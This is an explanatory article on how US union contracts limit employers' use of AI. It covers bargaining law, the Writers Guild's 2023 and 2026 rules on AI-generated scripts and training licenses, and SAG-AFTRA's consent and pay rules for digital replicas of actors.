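# AI provisions in union contracts as specifications of acceptable AI use

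## How a union contract can limit an employer's use of AI

AI provisions in union contracts are binding terms on how an employer may use artificial intelligence in union members' work. Since 2023, unions and employers in the United States have agreed to such terms for screenwriters, actors, journalists, hospital staff, public employees and video game developers. Some provisions forbid certain uses of AI. Others require the employer to pay for a use, have a person check the output, or notify the union and negotiate before introducing a tool.

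Most other rules on acceptable AI use are set by one side, as when a company publishes AI principles that it can rewrite without asking anyone. A contract clause is agreed by two parties with opposed interests, and a neutral third party can enforce it. The clauses are therefore evidence of which AI uses workers will make concessions to restrict. They also raise the question of whether people affected by an AI system could write rules for it through bargaining. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, is confident that they could. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026), which it published, rests on the claim that workers are best placed to identify what AI does to their jobs and what protection they need. Employers' lawyers tend to start from a company's need to adapt as the technology changes. Much of the commentary comes from one of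 these two camps, so contract texts and rulings deserve more weight than either side's account of them.

### The contract and the people who make it

A union contract, or collective bargaining agreement, sets terms of work for everyone in a defined group of jobs, called the bargaining unit. Under the National Labor Relations Act, the 1935 statute that governs most private employment in the US, a union that wins majority support in the unit becomes the exclusive representative of everyone in it, including people who voted against the union. The employer cannot offer individuals separate terms unless the contract allows it, as actors' contracts do for pay above the minimum.

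A committee of union staff and elected members usually negotiates with managers and their lawyers on the workers' behalf. Once the two sides reach a tentative deal, union members normally vote on whether to ratify it. Most unions' rules require this vote, though federal law does not.

Union contracts run for a fixed term, commonly about three years, so a clause written in 2023 may have to govern AI tools that its negotiators had never seen. During the term, the union typically promises not to strike, and in return the employer accepts arbitration of disputes. The union's leverage is therefore greatest when the contract is about to expire, and until then it depends heavily on the contract's existing wording.

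### From grievance to remedy

Suppose a contract requires sixty days' notice of any new AI tool, and the company starts using one without telling the union. The union or a worker in the unit files a grievance, a written complaint that identifies the clause and the breach and must usually be filed within days or weeks. A supervisor meets with the union and responds first, and more senior managers take up the grievance if it isn't resolved. Many grievances end in these meetings. If this one doesn't, the union decides whether to pay for arbitration. The union at Politico went to arbitration over newsroom AI tools.

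The union and employer pick the arbitrator together, often from a list, and generally split the fee. The arbitrator hears witnesses, reads the contract and issues a written ruling. An arbitrator can interpret the contract but cannot add to it, so an unfair or badly designed AI tool may still comply with it. Where the wording is vague, the arbitrator can decide the case based on bargaining notes and past practice.

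If the union wins, the arbitrator can order the company to stop using the tool, return to negotiations, or repay lost wages. Contracts rarely set a penalty in advance, so the remedy is hard to predict when no one lost pay because of the breach. Courts will enforce the ruling, and since a group of Supreme Court decisions in 1960, they have seldom reconsidered the merits of the dispute.

### What an employer must bargain over

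Arbitration helps only a union that already has a clause. To get one, the union needs the employer to negotiate, and the law requires that only for some subjects. Under the National Labor Relations Act, both sides must bargain in good faith over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which are known as the mandatory subjects. The employer may not make changes to these before bargaining. It must meet the union, hand over the information the union needs to understand the problem, and consider the union's proposals, but it does not have to agree to any of them. If talks reach a genuine deadlock, the union can strike and the employer can generally put its final offer into effect.

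Any other lawful subject is permissive. The parties can discuss it and write the result into an enforceable contract, but neither may insist on it to the point of deadlock. For instance, a union and a company could agree on which products the company's AI models should go into, though the union could not lawfully hold up the whole contract over it.

Two decisions help establish whether an employer must bargain over a new technology. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964) arose at a factory in Emeryville, California. Four days before the maintenance workers' contract expired, the company told their union that it was giving the work to an outside contractor and that a new contract would be pointless. It expected to save about $225,000 a year, largely through lower fringe benefits, new schedules and stricter work quotas. The Court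 held that the company had to bargain over the decision itself, because the same work would continue in the same plant, the company was investing no capital, and bargaining often solves problems with labor costs. The justices upheld an order to restore the maintenance operation and reinstate the workers with back pay, more than five years after they lost their jobs.

Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to limit its scope. He wrote that a company need not bargain over decisions that "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control", such as investing in labor-saving machinery or shutting down altogether, even when they end jobs.

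That view gained support from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). A cleaning company was losing money on its contract with a Brooklyn nursing home, failed to get a higher fee, and ended the contract. About 35 workers, who had voted for a union that spring, got three days' notice that they would lose their jobs. The Court held, seven to two, that the company had no duty to bargain over its decision to leave. It set a balancing test for decisions that substantially affect whether people keep their jobs, under which an employer must bargain only if the benefit to labor relations outweighs the burden on the business. The majority reasoned that management might need speed or secrecy and that a union would mostly use the talks to delay the closing. In dissent, Justice William Brennan objected that the test considered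 management's interests but not the workers'.

The company still had to bargain over the effects of its decision. Nobody in the case disputed that, and the company had already agreed on severance pay with the union. Effects bargaining can cover who is laid off first, what workers receive and whether they can transfer elsewhere, but the decision itself is already settled. The Court added that this bargaining must take place "in a meaningful manner and at a meaningful time".

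In a footnote to its 1981 opinion, the Supreme Court left automation to be judged on the facts of each case, and it has not settled the matter since, so whether an employer must bargain over an AI purchase is open to argument. A company that saves on wages by buying a chatbot to answer the customer questions its staff now answer is much like the employer in Fibreboard. One that spends heavily to rebuild its whole service around software can use Stewart's argument, and many projects will have elements of both. Tools that schedule, monitor or discipline people raise less doubt, because the Court listed production quotas and work rules among the matters that are almost entirely about the employment relationship. The duty to bargain is therefore more certain for AI that supervises workers than for AI that replaces them, which is a problem for unions whose members fear replacement most.

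### A new tool in the middle of a contract

Suppose a delivery company's contract with its drivers has two years left and does not mention AI. The company buys software that analyzes video from cameras in the trucks, scores each driver and flags long stops for possible discipline. Discipline and monitoring are mandatory subjects of bargaining, so the company would ordinarily have to bargain with the union before using the software.

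Its likely defense is the management-rights clause, a passage in many contracts that lists decisions the employer may make alone. The nearest real case involved cameras without AI. *NLRB Weakens Ability of Employers to Rely on Management Rights Clauses*, by the law firm Vedder, describes how Endurance Environmental Solutions relied on such a clause to justify installing cameras in all 400 of its trucks without bargaining with the drivers' union. The dispute went to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the statute, and raised the question of how specific a clause must be to sign away the union's right to bargain.

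The NLRB's answer has changed with its membership. In 2019, as it announced in *Board Adopts Contract Coverage Standard*, it began asking only whether the contract's language covered the change, which favored employers. In December 2024, as it announced in *Board Returns to ‘Clear and Unmistakable Waiver’ Standard*, it used the Endurance case to return to an older, stricter rule that general contract language does not satisfy. Several federal appeals courts have rejected that rule, including the one in Washington, D.C., which can review any NLRB decision.

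Marvin Kaplan, a former NLRB chair who now advises employers, still described the strict rule as current in August 2026. In *When AI Sets the Bargaining Table* (2026), a podcast from the law firm Jackson Lewis, he said that most contracts have no AI language and that employers mostly fall back on management-rights clauses, which he cautioned them not to trust too far. The rule may not last. That same month, *A New NLRB Majority*, from the law firm Taft, listed Endurance among the precedents the agency's new majority might overturn. The majority's first reversal, in September, concerned a different issue, discipline for workers who lose their temper on picket lines and in similar settings, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. A union that relies on its general right to bargain over AI therefore depends on a doctrine that has reversed twice since 2019.

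If the delivery company's clause allows it to install the software, the company would normally still have to notify the union and bargain over the effects. Kaplan says so, and so does Adam Forman, another lawyer at a management-side firm, in Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026). For the drivers, the talks would mainly be about whether a low score can lead to discipline, who looks at the footage first, and whether coaching comes before a warning. These may matter more to a driver than whether the company has the software. But the drivers have probably promised not to strike until the contract expires, so they would have little leverage in the talks.

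A specific AI clause would put the drivers in a much better position. Bloomberg Law reported in *Case* (2026) that the NLRB had ruled against three Texas symphony orchestras, which together formed a single employer. The orchestras had changed contract terms on wages and emergencies partway through their agreement with the musicians' union. The employer had no right to impose the changes, which the union did not have to discuss. By the same logic, if the drivers' contract barred discipline based on automated scores, the company could not bargain to deadlock and then impose such discipline. It would need the union's consent or have to wait for the contract to expire.

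The clause also lets the union take a grievance to an arbitrator, who can hear it even when the NLRB cannot decide cases. The agency recently went 345 days without enough members to do so, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *After a year without a quorum*. Its remedies can also be weak. In February 2026, it declined to make employers compensate workers for an unlawful refusal to bargain when the employer is contesting the union's election victory, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026).

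### Who is covered

Different rules apply to government employers and in other countries. The National Labor Relations Act excludes public employers. State law governs bargaining by state and local employees, and ranges from broad rights to outright bans in a few states; most public employees cannot lawfully strike. A separate statute covers federal agencies and lets each one choose whether to negotiate over the technology its staff use. In much of Europe, a union and an employers' association settle terms for a whole industry, and some governments, such as France's, can extend the agreement to firms that never signed it. German works councils, which employees elect in each workplace, have a separate legal right to a say over technology that monitors staff. Hollywood is the nearest American equivalent to sector-wide bargaining, because the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers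 (AMPTP) negotiates for the major studios together. *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, published in November 2026 by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, argues for sector-wide bargaining over AI in the US.

Most American workers have no union contract that could limit their employer's use of AI. Unions represented 16.5 million wage and salary workers in 2025, or 11.2% of the total, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). That includes 1.8 million people who report no union affiliation but whose jobs are covered by a contract. The rate was 36.4% in the public sector and 6.8% in the private sector. By occupation, it was 35.9% in education, training and library work and 4.4% in computer and mathematical jobs. By industry, it was 12.8% in film and sound recording, 3.5% in publishing and 1.1% in finance, excluding insurance. The figures for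 small industries are rough because the bureau asks only a quarter of its survey sample about unions and has no October data due to a government shutdown.

This uneven coverage limits what the clauses can show about workers' preferences. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, counts 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. Bank staff and programmers, whose work AI is also changing quickly, have hardly any union contracts. Observers told Bloomberg Government that unions representing a large share of an industry's workers find AI limits easier to win. A missing clause may therefore mean that workers did not object to a use of AI, that they objected but failed to win a limit, or that they had no union to negotiate one.

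## Screenwriters: the Writers Guild agreements of 2023 and 2026

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) is two unions, West and East, that bargain together for film and television writers. Their contract with the AMPTP, the Minimum Basic Agreement, sets a minimum fee for each kind of writing job and a procedure for deciding screen credit. In 2023, after a strike, the two sides added an article on generative AI. In 2026, they expanded one paragraph of that article.

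### What each side wanted in 2023

As the previous contract expired on May 1, 2023, the WGA (2023) drew up a table of its proposals and the studios' answers, with AI listed last, after pay, staffing and streaming. For projects under its contract, the Guild wanted to bar AI from writing or rewriting "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, stories and other covered writing. It also wanted to bar the use of AI text as source material (an existing work, such as a novel, that a script adapts) and the use of covered writing to train AI. By the Guild's account, the AMPTP rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings about advances in technology.

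In a document that Fortune (2023) quoted that July, the AMPTP, which represents the studios, argued that earlier contracts already excluded any "corporate or impersonal purveyor" of writing, so only a person could be a writer and receive credit. It added that AI material has no copyright protection, which complicates credit when a writer uses AI. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether the contract needed new rules than about whether AI could be an author.

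The strike began on May 2. By August, the AMPTP had put its position into contract language, which the television station WPTV quoted. Under that language, generative AI was not a writer because it was not a person, and its text was not literary material. Its use would not affect a writer's pay, credit or separated rights. Separated rights are those that the writer of original material keeps even though the company owns the copyright, such as the right to payment for sequels.

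In a statement during the strike, the AMPTP said the sides were close on AI and complained that the Guild had not answered a request to identify remaining gaps in the offer. It said the Guild was holding firm on mandatory staffing. This is the employers' version, but the final article follows the wording of the August offer closely on these points. That offer came more than three months into the strike, so its pressure may well have produced the offer, even if other issues then kept writers on strike.

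Writers could return to work on September 27, after 148 days on strike, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *Inside the WGA and AMPTP collective bargaining agreement* (2023). Of the Guild's three demands on AI, the studios largely accepted the one on source material. The Guild had also asked for a ban on AI writing but got a definition of authorship instead, and the question of training stayed open.

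### The rules in the 2023 article

The WGA (2023) memorandum of agreement contains the full text of the new Article 72. The article describes generative AI as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content, and gives ChatGPT and Midjourney as examples. Visual-effects software and programs for operational or analytical tasks count as "traditional AI", and most of the article does not apply to them. The rules bind the companies that signed the contract and the writers who work for them, but not AI developers.

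| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is not a writer, and its text is not literary material | Companies | Nothing; it always applies, to traditional and generative AI alike |
| Disclosure of AI-generated text | Companies | A company gives a writer unpublished AI-generated text and instructs the writer to base a script or other literary material on it |
| AI text cannot reduce the writer's pay, credit or separated rights | Companies | The same instruction, or a writer's own use of AI with the company's consent |
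| Consent and company policies | Writers | A writer wants to use generative AI on the job |
| No compulsory use | Companies | A company would make use of a text-generating AI program a condition of employment |
| Reservation of legal claims, including over training | Neither side | Nothing; each side keeps its existing rights |
| Meetings on current and planned AI use | Companies | The Guild asks; at least twice a year, subject to confidentiality agreements |

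The disclosure duty is narrower than the Guild's guidance to its members suggests. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page the Guild updated in November 2026, says that a company must tell writers whether any material it gives them contains AI-generated text. The contract requires this only when the text is unpublished and the company tells the writer to base a script on it. Under that wording, an executive who passes on a chatbot's criticisms of a writer's draft, or hands over AI-written background research, may not have to disclose the use of AI.

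The restriction to unpublished text creates another gap. A company could publish an AI-written story online and then hire a writer to adapt it, as if it were a novel. The companies also promised not to publish or exploit AI text to evade the rule. To enforce that promise, the Guild would have to show why the company published the story, which may be difficult if the story found some readers.

A writer needs the company's permission to use generative AI, and the company can refuse, for instance because AI text might weaken its copyright. The company can generate a draft of its own without the writer's permission, but it cannot require the writer to use ChatGPT or a similar program to produce the script. It can still require software that generates no written material, such as a plagiarism checker.

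The status of AI text also depends on who adds it to the script. If a writer includes AI text with the company's consent, the result counts as literary material and the writer is its author. The same text does not count as literary material if the company supplies it. This settles a problem Fortune had raised with the studios' early position, under which nobody might get credit when a writer collaborated with AI. A writer who uses AI secretly has no assurance of credit, because the contract protects only use that the company has approved.

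### A studio hands over an AI-generated draft

The contract gives the example of a studio that generates a complete screenplay with AI, gives it to a writer with no other material, and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay without a treatment, the prose outline that sometimes comes first. It must also pay a supplement for scripts written without assigned material, where the writer would normally have to invent the story too.

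For May 2026 to May 2027, AMPTP's *2026 WGA Basic Agreement Wage Rate Tables* (2026) list a screenplay minimum of $103,822 for a film costing $5 million or more, and a supplement of $23,077. The total, $126,899, matches the minimum in WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* (2026) for an original screenplay without a treatment. If the AI draft counted as an earlier writer's script, the studio would owe only the rewrite fee.

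| Job | Film costing $5 million or more | Cheaper film |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite of another writer's script | $46,152 | $30,273 |
| "Page-one" rewrite, replacing nearly everything | $57,500 | $31,500 |
| Rewrite of an AI-generated script | $126,899 | $61,990 |

On the more expensive film, the rule is worth $80,747 to the writer, who gets 2.75 times the ordinary rewrite fee. On a cheaper film, the writer gets about twice that fee. The page-one fee, new in 2026, narrows the gap a little, but it applies only if the writer's contract uses that term. These fees are minimums, so the rule matters less to established writers who already earn far more.

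The AI draft is also disregarded when credit is decided. If it counted as source material, the writer would be treated as adapting someone else's work. According to WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ*, a television writer whose episode came from source material previously received a "Teleplay by" credit and about two-thirds of the fixed residual, the payment for reuse, that "Written by" would have brought. The 2026 contract raises that residual to the full amount if nobody else has a story credit.

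For films, credited writers share residuals of 1.2% of the distributor's gross receipts from streaming and most television reuse. On $10 million of such receipts, that's $120,000, nearly as much as the minimum fee for the script. A writer who had to share credit with the author of an earlier draft could lose much of that money. Under Article 72, a writer who revises an AI draft is treated as the first writer when credit is decided and remains eligible for separated rights.

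If the studio later hires a second writer to revise the script, the project proceeds as if the first writer had written it from scratch. The second writer gets the ordinary rewrite minimum, and the first writer's version counts in deciding the credit.

### Authorship instead of a ban

Article 72 does not stop a studio from generating scripts with AI, though readers of the early summaries could easily have missed this. Fortune (2023), reporting on the deal in September, and DLA Piper both wrote that AI cannot write or rewrite literary material, which was how the Guild had worded its opening demand. In the final contract, that statement is true only because the definition of literary material excludes anything AI writes. LRI Online's labor-relations commentary *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* concluded that AI can still write first drafts.

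The definition is effective because the older contract already bases fees, credits, residuals and separated rights on who wrote the literary material and what the company had assigned beforehand. Once AI text is excluded from those calculations, the existing pay scales and credit procedures can be applied as they are. Nobody has to measure how much of a script came from a machine or keep a list of permitted tools. The rule also doesn't go out of date as models improve, because a brilliant AI draft has the same status as a poor one. In a contract that runs for years without revision, this is a considerable advantage over rules that depend on what AI can do.

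The studios also gave up little by accepting the definition. They want copyright in their films, and LRI Online argues that this gives them a reason to keep human writers substantially involved, because the U.S. Copyright Office does not treat AI-generated content as copyrightable. LRI Online called the contract article a compromise in which both sides got what they wanted, but noted that the Copyright Office could change its position. Writers would then still be entitled to their fees for revising AI drafts, but studios would have less reason to hire them to do it.

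The rule's main weakness as protection for jobs is that it sets what a writer earns once hired but doesn't require the company to hire anyone. A studio might normally pay one writer for an original screenplay and another to rewrite it, at combined minimums of $173,051. If an AI draft lets it hire only one writer, it pays $126,899 and saves $46,152. Without Article 72, it would have saved $126,899. The rule removes most of the financial incentive, but one of the two writers is still out of work. It has even less effect when a writer uses AI with permission and finishes in half the time, or when an executive tests twenty AI-generated premises before calling a writer.

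A separate part of the 2023 agreement requires most television series to hire at least three writer-producers, and more writers as the number of episodes rises, according to DLA Piper. The requirement does not apply when one writer or team writes every episode. These staffing rules don't mention AI, but they probably do more than Article 72 to keep a company from replacing part of a writing staff with software.

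It's hard to tell how much these provisions have mattered in practice. In 2025, the Guild's magazine, Written By, reported that the Guild had met with every major studio and had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material or assigning writers to work on AI output. The rule may have deterred the studios, or they may not have found AI scripts worth having. The Guild also relies on what studios disclose and members notice, so it could have missed some use. Writers have lost work since the strike. In its summary of the 2026 deal, the Guild refers to an industry contraction that has reduced the number of jobs, but it does not blame AI for that.

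Some critics doubt that the Guild should have settled for such rules. Grindley argues in *A Pyrrhic Victory?* that provisions meant to curb AI rest on the implicit assumption that companies will use it. That is true of the AI-draft example, which sets out how studios can lawfully do what the Guild first tried to forbid. Still, a ban would have been hard to police inside a studio's development office, whereas a writer who receives an AI draft and a low fee knows that something is wrong, provided the studio admits where the draft came from.

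Some companies now ask to have AI transcribe pitch meetings, in which writers describe a project aloud, usually without pay. The Guild tells members to refuse because a transcript amounts to free written material. Article 72 has no rule on transcription, so the Guild has to rely on this advice and on its older campaign against unpaid writing.

### Training on scripts

The Guild did not win its opening demand on training in 2023. Instead, each side reserved its rights because the law was uncertain. As its one example, the contract says that television writers who have kept certain rights in their work, or the Guild on their behalf, may still argue that those rights cover training AI on it. The Guild's summary is broader and reserves the claim that training on writers' material violates the contract or other law. Because the reservation is mutual, the studios can also argue that they may train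 on the scripts they own.

As *Written By* acknowledges, the companies generally hold the copyright in the scripts, so it is mainly the companies, rather than the writers, that can sue an AI developer for copying them. In December 2024, the Guild wrote to the heads of seven companies, including Disney, Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery, urging them to act against what it calls the theft of writers' work. In October 2026, WGA West also joined two briefs supporting the plaintiffs in The New York Times' case against Microsoft and OpenAI.

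The Guild therefore wants the studios as allies against developers that copied scripts without permission. But a studio that enforces its copyright may end up selling a license, and the Guild wants writers to get some of that money. The 2026 negotiations dealt with writers' share of licensing money.

### The 2026 addition

Fortune (2026) reported that the 2026 talks produced a surprise deal within weeks, in contrast to the strike three years earlier. The main issue was the Guild's health fund, which was running short of money. The companies and the Guild agreed on changes that should bring the fund at least $321 million over the contract's term. WGA East says the negotiators accepted a term of four years instead of three to get these changes. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456, according to the WGA (2026). It runs from May 2, 2026, to May 1, 2030.

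The 2026 contract keeps the 2023 AI rules and adds a duty to notify the Guild about training licenses. Under the memorandum from the WGA (2026), a company must notify the Guild in writing if it has licensed literary material to an outside firm, in return for payment, to train a generative AI system that is commercially available to the public and creates new outputs. The Guild can then ask for a meeting about the license, including "remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements. The 2026 actors' contract has a parallel notice rule.

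Disney would have to notify the Guild if it sold its scripts to a chatbot developer for cash, but not if it trained its own model on them or paid a contractor to build a private tool for its executives. A deal for free software instead of money could lead to a dispute over what counts as payment. The Guild might still learn about in-house projects at its twice-yearly meetings with each company, which cover planned uses of AI in development and production.

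Whether the notice rule covers finished films could become another point of dispute. The WGA tells members that it covers licenses of their scripts or of "the produced projects based on those scripts", but the contract mentions only literary material. A studio that licensed its film library to a developer of video-generating AI could say that it had licensed only pictures and sound, and the Guild would answer that the screenplay is part of the film. Video developers have more use for films than for scripts, so the answer would determine whether the rule applies to the licenses most useful to them.

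The more hopeful reading is that the Guild can build on the 2026 terms. Jackson Lewis, a management-side law firm, says they emphasize transparency, notice and the ability to monitor how companies use AI. The Guild has to know about a deal before it can demand a share, and the contract now names payment for training as a subject for discussion. The Guild has also improved modest terms before. In 2023, it won a guaranteed second paid draft for screenwriters earning up to 200% of the minimum, and in 2026 it raised the limit to 225%. A bonus for popular streaming shows rose from 50% to 75% of the residual over the same period. However, both of those terms provided money from the start, which the training clause does not.

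Other observers thought the new provision did little. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) concluded that licensing writers' work would become only slightly more onerous for studios, and The Ankler (2026), a Hollywood trade publication, wrote that AI "largely got a pass" in the talks. The contract's wording mostly supports this view. A company must notify the Guild when it grants a license, but it does not have to do so beforehand, and the contract sets no deadline. The company needs no one's consent and does not have to pay writers. Confidentiality terms may keep the Guild from telling members what their scripts sold for. The 2026 text also preserves the companies' rights under federal labor law, whereas the 2023 text preserved only the Guild's.

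For now, the clause gives the Guild little more than information. Its value will depend on whether studios sign the kind of licenses it covers and whether writers are willing to strike over payment for them in 2030. The most valuable training deals may already be done by then.

The clause also doesn't affect developers that obtain scripts without a license. In October 2026, WGA East turned to software to address that problem (Phillips, 2026, *Writers Guild East Inks Deal With AI-Shielding Software Company*). The union now offers members a free program called Cloak, which is meant to scramble a document so that people can read it but most AI models can't. Writers can use it on the copies they send to agents and potential buyers, often before any company bound by the Guild's contract has bought the script.

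## Film and television actors: consent for digital replicas and limits on synthetic performers

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, joined the writers on strike in July 2023. AI threatened actors more personally than writers, because a studio could copy an actor's face and voice. The contract that ended the strike dealt mainly with these copies, called digital replicas, and required consent and pay for most uses of them. It did less about synthetic performers, which are AI-generated characters that look or sound human but don't resemble any particular person. In 2026, the union and the AMPTP closed several gaps in the replica rules and set stricter conditions for putting a synthetic performer in a human role.

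### The dispute over scanning background actors

When SAG-AFTRA announced its strike on July 13, 2023, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, said the studios had proposed to scan background actors (extras), pay them for one day and own the scans. Gizmodo quoted him as saying that the company could then use a person's likeness in any project forever, without asking or paying again. The union's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) repeated the charge four days later but put the pay at half a day. It also accused the studios of wanting to create new scenes for principal actors without their informed consent, and to train AI on performances without paying for them.

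The producers denied the claim about background actors, according to Next TV's *Hollywood Actors Strike, Say Producers Proposed Tangible Today, Super-Scary, Here-and-Now Plan*. The AMPTP said its proposal limited use of the scan to the production that had hired the person, and that any other use would need consent and payment. The final contract does require both. The union could therefore present the rule as a result of the strike, while the studios could say they had offered it in July.

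AI was still in dispute in November, when the union rejected what the studios called their "last, best, and final" offer. Confino (2023) reported that the studios wanted to scan actors who earned more than the union minimum and use their likenesses in future productions. The union wanted consent and payment for such use. The sides settled within days, ending a 118-day strike, and 86% of the union's national board approved the deal. Some board members complained publicly that the AI terms had too many loopholes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections* (2023).

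### What the 2023 contract covers

SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) divides AI performances into four categories, and an actor's rights depend heavily on the category.

| Category | Consent | Pay | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment-based replica: a copy made in connection with an acting job, with the actor's physical participation | For the scan, for new material in the same production, and again for any other production | Scanning counts as work; the replica's scenes earn the days the actor would have worked; at least the day rate in another production | Scenes that stay substantially as scripted; work the actor's pay already covers |
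| Independently created replica: a recognizable copy of an actor who has no job on the production | In writing, before use | Negotiable, with contributions to the union's benefit funds | Uses the First Amendment protects, such as satire and biography |
| Background actor replica: a copy of an extra, made with the extra's physical participation | As for an employment-based replica | A day's pay for a separate scanning day; an actor's minimum if the replica plays a principal role | Scenes that stay substantially as scripted; "tiling", or duplicating footage of a crowd |
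| Synthetic performer: an AI-generated character who resembles nobody identifiable | None in most cases, but the producer must notify the union | The union can bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any" | Non-human characters |

For an employment-based replica, pay depends on how many days of work the replica replaces. Suppose a producer hires an actor for one day and uses her replica in scenes that would have taken her four more days. The producer must pay her for those four days at her daily rate or the union minimum, whichever is higher. She also earns residuals as if she had performed the scenes in person. The producer estimates the number of days in good faith, using objective criteria. As with the writers' rule on AI drafts, the producer can use the technology but saves little or nothing on the minimum fee, though it can still save on sets, travel and crew.

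An actor gets no extra pay for a digital replica's work if the actor's fee already covers the time that work would have taken. In the contract's example, an actor with a major role in a one-hour show works for three days, and the replica does the equivalent of three more. The producer owes nothing extra because the fee would have covered all six days.

Truthdig's *SAG-AFTRA's New Contract Falls Short on AI* described film actors who earn more than $80,000 per picture as exempt, and counted this as another loophole. Under the contract's wording, the producer doesn't owe these actors the extra replica payments but still needs their consent. To use the replica in a different film, the producer also has to negotiate with the actor, who can refuse until the offer is high enough.

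Background actors have less protection. Beyond pay for the scan, the contract sets no fee for using a background actor's replica as a background actor in the same film. However, the producer may not use the replica to avoid hiring that person, or to replace background actors needed to reach a scene's "coverage maximum", the number who must work on union terms. Once the producer has hired that many, it has more freedom to fill the rest of a crowd digitally.

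The consent rules have a broad exception for material that remains "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Producers also do not need consent for ordinary post-production work, such as removing noise, changing the timing, or making "an adjustment in dialogue or narration". A separate exception covers stunts that would put a person's life or health at serious risk.

A synthetic performer requires an individual's consent in one case. If a producer prompts an AI system with an actor's name and a facial feature, and the result has that actor's recognizable eyes or mouth, the producer must get the actor's consent and negotiate over the use. But a producer who got the same eyes by describing them, without naming anyone, could argue that the clause doesn't apply.

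Disputes under all these rules go to arbitration, and the arbitrator can award only money. An actor who finds an unauthorized replica in a finished film may win damages, but the arbitrator can't order the studio to cut the scene.

### Consent when the job depends on it

A producer can refuse to hire an actor who declines to be scanned, as SAG-AFTRA admits in its *FAQs on AI*, written for members after the 2023 deal. The union argues that producers have always been free to turn people down for almost any lawful reason, and that some were already making scans a condition of employment by hiding the consent in the fine print or sending actors to be scanned without warning. The contract requires the producer to give 48 hours' notice of a scan, or to tell the actor at the time of hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The actor must separately sign or initial the consent.

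This gives an actor time to call an agent or the union, and producers who badly want a particular star may drop the scan. An actor hoping for a two-day part lacks that leverage and will probably sign. Writers have a stronger right, because a company cannot require them to use AI to write.

Actors have more control over later uses of the replica. A studio that wants to use it in another film must ask again, with a reasonably specific description of the planned use, and generally can't get this consent when it first hires the actor. By then the actor has already had the original job, so refusing risks only the new fee and perhaps the studio's goodwill. The rule therefore prevents studios from requiring background actors to sign away all future uses to get a day's work, which the union said in July 2023 that the studios wanted to do.

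An exception lets a studio ask a principal actor at the start for consent covering several projects planned together, such as a trilogy, if it describes the use in each. That consent is valid only if the studio also hires the actor for the later projects, or if the actor has died by the time they go into production. Consent given in life, even on the first day of a job, generally continues after death and can bind the actor's heirs unless the actor limited it.

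### Gaps that the 2026 contract closed

The 2026 contract runs from July 1, 2026, to June 30, 2030. Its changes to the replica rules mostly fix problems members and critics had found in the 2023 text, as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) shows.

Studios no longer need to scan an actor to make a replica, because they can build one from the footage they shot for the film. The 2023 definition of an employment-based replica required the actor's "physical participation", so a studio could argue that a replica made without a scan didn't count. It wasn't an independently created replica either, because the actor had a job on the film. The new contract treats it as employment-based, so the same rules on consent and pay apply.

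The parties also defined "scripted" to cover only a script that the actor received by the last day she performed the scene. For example, an actor might film a scene in which her character refuses a bribe, and the studio might later rewrite it so that the character accepts. Under the 2023 wording, the studio could have altered her performance digitally and argued that the scene was still as scripted because it matched the new script. A studio may still be able to change a few words without asking, since the agents' summary lists no change to the exception for adjusting dialogue.

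The studios conceded more on dubbing. The 2023 contract let them use AI to make an actor appear to speak another language, with matching lips and voice, without the actor's consent. The union defended this at the time as a continuation of existing dubbing rules. The 2026 contract requires consent for dubbing with a replica, but only in productions that begin principal photography on or after July 1, 2027.

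In 2026, SAG-AFTRA also negotiated a ban on using digital replicas during strikes. The ban applies only when a use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work, so a studio could still finish a scene that needs no consent because it follows the script. In its 2024 bulletin to members, *A.I. Digital Replicas*, the union had acknowledged that a studio could keep using a replica during a strike if the actor had consented beforehand, but insisted that this would not weaken a strike.

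The 2023 contract had no rules on storing replicas, and the union referred worried members to state privacy laws. Studios must now give access only to people with a legitimate business need and make "commercially reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized use or copying. To prove a breach after a leak, the union would therefore have to show that the studio's security was inadequate.

A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it. It can end that responsibility only if the union approves the buyer's finances and the buyer agrees in writing to follow the rules and accept arbitration. The union has 21 days to respond and cannot unreasonably refuse. The 2024 bulletin said that the obligations already passed to the buyer, but the union's earlier FAQs had warned that bankruptcy law might create exceptions. An actor can now pursue the original studio over a buyer's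 misuse, if that studio still has money.

The weakest change limits when a producer can ask to scan an actor. The producer must have an "articulable business reason", and avoiding expensive reshoots would probably qualify. According to the agents' summary, the producer doesn't automatically have to disclose its reason, and it may not have to even if asked. The rule may discourage studios from routinely scanning whole casts, but a producer with a plausible reason can still refuse to hire anyone who declines. The rule also matters less as studios learn to make replicas from ordinary footage.

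The new contract also sets a minimum price for independently created replicas, which previously had none. A producer who licenses an actor's existing replica must pay at least the day performer rate, plus residuals if a live performance would have earned them. The minimum helps less famous actors most, since stars could already negotiate more.

### How a studio can use a synthetic performer

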